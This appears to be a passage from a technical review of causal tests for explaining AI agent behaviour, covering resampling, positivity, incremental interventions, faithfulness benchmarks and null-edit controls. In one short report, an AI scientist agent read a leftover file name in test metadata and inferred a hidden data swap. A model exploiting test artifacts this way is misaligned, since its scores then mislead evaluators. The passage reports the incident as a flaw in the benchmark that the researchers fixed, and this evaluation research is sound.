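Part of this dispute disappears because the steps of a run are ordered in time. Suppose an agent notes that a file is locked, repeats the fact two lines later, and then decides what to do using only the first note. Conditional filling would give the repetition credit for the decision, as it gave credit to the unused input in Janzing and colleagues' example. Resampling would not, because the evaluator keeps the first note, redraws the repetition, and sees the same decision. Resampling holds fixed only what came before the step, so it is a true intervention that draws its replacement from the agent's own policy.

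However, if the decision depended only on the repetition, resampling would still measure no effect, because the agent would nearly always write the same thing again. Rewriting the repetition by hand would reveal the dependence but leave the agent with contradictory notes.

Resampling can also make a step the agent ignores appear to influence the outcome if evaluators select runs by what happened after the redraw, as the stricter importance measure in *Thought Branches* does. A later sentence can reveal what the agent had already decided, just as the second input revealed the first.

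### Actions that never occur

Statisticians who study medical treatments have a name for the underlying obstacle. *Positivity* is the requirement that every action being compared has a non-zero probability in every situation where the comparison applies:

π(a | h) > 0

where h is the history so far and a is the action. If doctors never give a drug to patients with kidney disease, their records cannot show what the drug would do to those patients. In the same way, a million recorded runs of the courier would contain no information about the stairs.

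A positivity violation limits what an evaluator can learn from recorded runs and resampling, but not from direct edits, because an evaluator who has the courier can send it up the stairs.

Long runs make the requirement harder to meet, because violations become more likely as the number of time points grows (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021, *Incremental causal effects*). Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, considers a trial that randomly assigns one of two treatments at each of ten times. With 1,024 possible sequences, the trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to keep the chance of missing any sequence below 1%. An agent rarely chooses among its options with equal probability, so its rarer sequences would take many more runs to observe.

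### Shifting probabilities instead of setting actions

Kennedy's solution is to change how often an action occurs instead of forcing it. The intervention multiplies the odds of the action by a chosen number δ. An action with probability π then has the new probability

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

With δ = 1.5, a probability of 50% becomes 60%, and 5% becomes 7.3%. A probability of zero stays at zero, so the intervention never requires an action the agent never takes, and the method does not need positivity.

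For the courier, the table shows what happens when an evaluator raises the odds of the right corridor.

| δ | Probability of the right corridor | Probability of the stairs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.850 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.810 |

As δ grows, the success rate approaches 0.80, the courier's rate when it always turns right. The curve shows how much success depends on how often the courier turns right, and no point on it requires sending the courier up the stairs.

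An evaluator who controls a language model's sampling software can do the same to a token by adding log δ to the token's score before the software converts scores to probabilities. For a whole sentence, the evaluator could reweight existing resamples, and neither method requires anyone to write a replacement. To estimate the effect of more frequent doubt, for example, they would give each continuation that opens with a doubt δ times the weight of the others.

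The protection is weaker for language models than for the courier, because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability. With δ = 10,000, a sentence with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about 1% of the time, and the model would then be continuing from text it almost never writes. Small shifts also accumulate over a run, as small differences do in transplanted reasoning. If an action's probability rises from 50% to 60% at each of 50 steps, a run that takes it every time becomes about 9,000 times as likely. Evaluators should therefore use modest values of δ.

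Kennedy describes these effects as more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how outcomes would change if the agent's habits changed gradually, but are less useful for choosing the best action. They also can't be used to assess a step the agent always performs the same way, since a probability of one stays at one.

### The courier under each method

Suppose the courier took the left corridor in the recorded run. Each test produces a correct figure, but the figures answer different questions.

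| Test | Success | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The courier takes a random route | 0.60 | How does this courier cope when something else picks its route? |
| An agent practised on every route takes a random one | 0.85 | How much does the route matter when every route is familiar? |
| The courier chooses again | 0.89 | How well do the courier's ordinary attempts go? |
| The courier chooses again, and the evaluator keeps only the runs that avoid the left corridor | 0.80 | How would the run have gone if the courier had made its other usual choice? |
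| A sign of a familiar kind closes the left corridor | 0.80 | How does the courier do when the left corridor is unavailable? |

Plain resampling gives a success rate of 0.89, only 0.01 below the left corridor's 0.90, so the choice looks almost irrelevant. Nine out of ten redraws repeat the original choice, which dilutes the effect just as near-copies of a resampled sentence do.

The practised agent's 0.85 is an average over three routes, while the 0.85 for δ = 9 is an average over two corridors. They measure different quantities and match only by coincidence.

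The last two tests agree because the courier responds to the sign by turning right and the sign changes nothing else. They would differ if the closure also crowded the right corridor with other couriers, or if the courier sometimes took the stairs instead. If it took the stairs in one closure out of ten, the success rate would drop to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73.

The results also differ, less obviously, when the courier turns right only on certain days. Suppose half of all days are busy, the right corridor succeeds 80% of the time on quiet days and 60% on busy ones, and the courier uses it only on quiet days. Restricted resampling still gives 0.80, because no redraw on a busy day goes right. Closing the left corridor on a random day gives 0.70. The 0.70 figure is better for planning repairs to the left corridor, and the 0.80 figure describes the choices the courier actually makes.

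### Models edited so that the reason is known

A test can give inaccurate results even when it addresses the right question, so researchers need to check it on cases where they already know the answer. They can create such cases by changing what a model believes.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for tests of written explanations. For a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?", they make two versions of a model, one that gives the capital as Berlin and one that gives it as London. Both answer "no", but for different reasons, so an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher, and its *causal diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it does. Guessing would score 0.50.

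They tried this on four tasks with two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. The table covers the four tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced, as well as CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Each average is the mean of the eight scores reported for that test.

| Test | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
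|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.286 | 0.46 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | 0.266 | 0.49 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.405 | 0.51 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.509 | 0.55 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.318 | 0.56 | 0.939 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, scoring significantly above chance in five of the eight measurements. The filler test scored 0.824 with one model and 0.280 with the other on the same fact-checking task, and early answering was similarly inconsistent. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a truncated explanation can be out-of-distribution, so the model's confidence may drop for that reason and not because the explanation was faithful. These results are good evidence that the cruder edits are unreliable, but they don't show that out-of-distribution inputs are the cause.

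Some of the known answers are doubtful. In the main experiments, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by putting new facts in the prompt, and the model may not have relied on them. To check, they measured whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to each model than the unfaithful one. It was nearly always less surprising in the fact-checking task, but in less than half of cases in a task about analogies. CC-SHAP's 0.939 comes from the analogy task, so it is weak evidence that CC-SHAP works.

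Tests that record only whether the answer changed did much worse than tests that measure how far its probability moved. With one model, the yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.008 on fact-checking, and the probability version scored 0.824. Much of this difference comes from the scoring rule, which counts a tie as a failure, because a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same result. Even so, evaluators lose useful information when they ignore probabilities.

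These results may not carry over to long runs. The explanations were short, and the researchers wrote most of them to match the edits, so the models were usually judging text they had not produced. On the multi-step reasoning task, no test scored significantly above chance. Paraphrasing did best here, but in von Recum and colleagues' much longer chains of thought it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Zaman and Srivastava didn't test resampling.

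*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises a similar concern about all such benchmarks, since each defines the true reason through a particular task and construction. It recommends treating faithfulness tests as related tests that measure different things. The artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues built for ROAR has the same limitation, because its "correct" ranking reflects the task and not the original model.

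### Edits that should change nothing

An evaluator who doesn't know the true cause can still check a test by making a *null edit*, which goes through the same procedure but should leave the outcome unchanged. Any change in the outcome then comes from the procedure or from chance.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows how large this change can be. The researchers used an image-editing program to remove objects from pictures and measured how much a model's answer probabilities shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a null edit, they told the program to reproduce the picture without changing its content. When the model reasoned before answering, the null edit shifted the probabilities by 0.079 on average, and removing an object shifted them by 0.060 more. The researchers rightly conclude that editing artifacts alone don't explain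 the effect of removing an object. But the null edit accounts for more than half of the total shift, so the uncorrected figure would greatly overstate the object's importance.

For agents, *ReplayRCA* uses a null edit as the placebo, meaning the agent repeats its original action. The score is the success rate over five continuations from a proposed correction, minus the success rate over five continuations from the original action. The 62 failed runs come from a simulated retail back office and average 66 steps, much longer than the explanations in the causal diagnosticity study.

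Replaying the original action at a random step, a null edit, led to success in 27.7% of continuations. Corrections proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points beyond this baseline. The null edit must be made at the same step as the real one, because the chance of recovery depends on where the run restarts. The same failures had recovered only 3.5% of the time when restarted before their first irreversible action, although the benchmark had selected them partly for that low rate.

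Replaying the agent's own action controls for luck and the effects of restarting, but not for unfamiliarity, because the agent's own action is familiar to it and the correction may not be. A second control should therefore use a harmless step in an unfamiliar form, such as a correct step written by another model. A third option is a random edit of the same size as the real one. *RolloutFaith* (2026) uses this control for changes inside models that predict future images, and matches the size each time the edit is applied.

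Null edits can also reveal faults in the replay. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state and let a fixed program continue without an edit. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

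An evaluator who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was exact. The fault never changed the final grade, but the experiment used no language model, so the fault's effect on a real agent is unknown. Comparing an unedited replay with the original run is still a simple way to catch such faults.

The edited version can differ from the original in ways the evaluator did not intend. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests AI scientists on altered gene data, where the researchers know how the correct answer should change. In some versions they only reorder and rename the data, so the answer should stay the same. During development, one agent read a file name left in the file's metadata and discovered from it that two genes had been swapped. The researchers now pass every version, including the original, through the same program before the agent sees it.

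### Planted causes in agent runs

Several benchmarks from 2026 plant a known cause in an agent's run. The largest, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to Jin and colleagues, its creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the altered run only if it failed. They did this across 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error.

Such benchmarks give a clear answer, but they would probably overstate how well resampling works. Redrawing a step will nearly always remove an inserted error that the agent would rarely make, but it won't remove a mistake the agent makes every time. Inserted errors can also stand out from the surrounding text, as Xu and Gao found. Shah avoided both problems by validating Causal Agent Replay on simulated models, but those lack the complications of real agents.

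Labels on natural failures are an unreliable substitute. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* compared the judgements of four frontier models with measured chances of success in 107 failed software-repair runs. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps that the models labelled as the first mistake. The models identified the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. A counterfactual test that disagreed with such labels could easily be more accurate than the labels.

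Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, introduce the cause during training instead of during the run. They trained three agents for Crafter, a survival game, with different rewards: one sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. A language model then used an explanation of an agent to predict its actions in edited game states. Their method tests each claim in an explanation by editing the state and running the agent. The language model predicted correctly 46% of the time with explanations from this method, compared with 20% with those from the strongest alternative.

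This score is true to the model in Chen and colleagues' sense, because it counts whatever the agent does in the edited state as correct, even if the edit merely confuses the agent. The method and the score also rely on the same kind of state editing, so the result doesn't show that direct edits identify what matters in normal play.

The known rewards could support a more independent check. Researchers could train a particular weakness into an agent, let it fail on its own in long runs, and see whether deletion, retraining and resampling each identify the steps where the weakness took effect. The mistake would come from the agent's own policy, so the methods could not find it just by detecting unfamiliar text. Researchers could also vary how consistently the agent makes the mistake to find when resampling stops detecting it.
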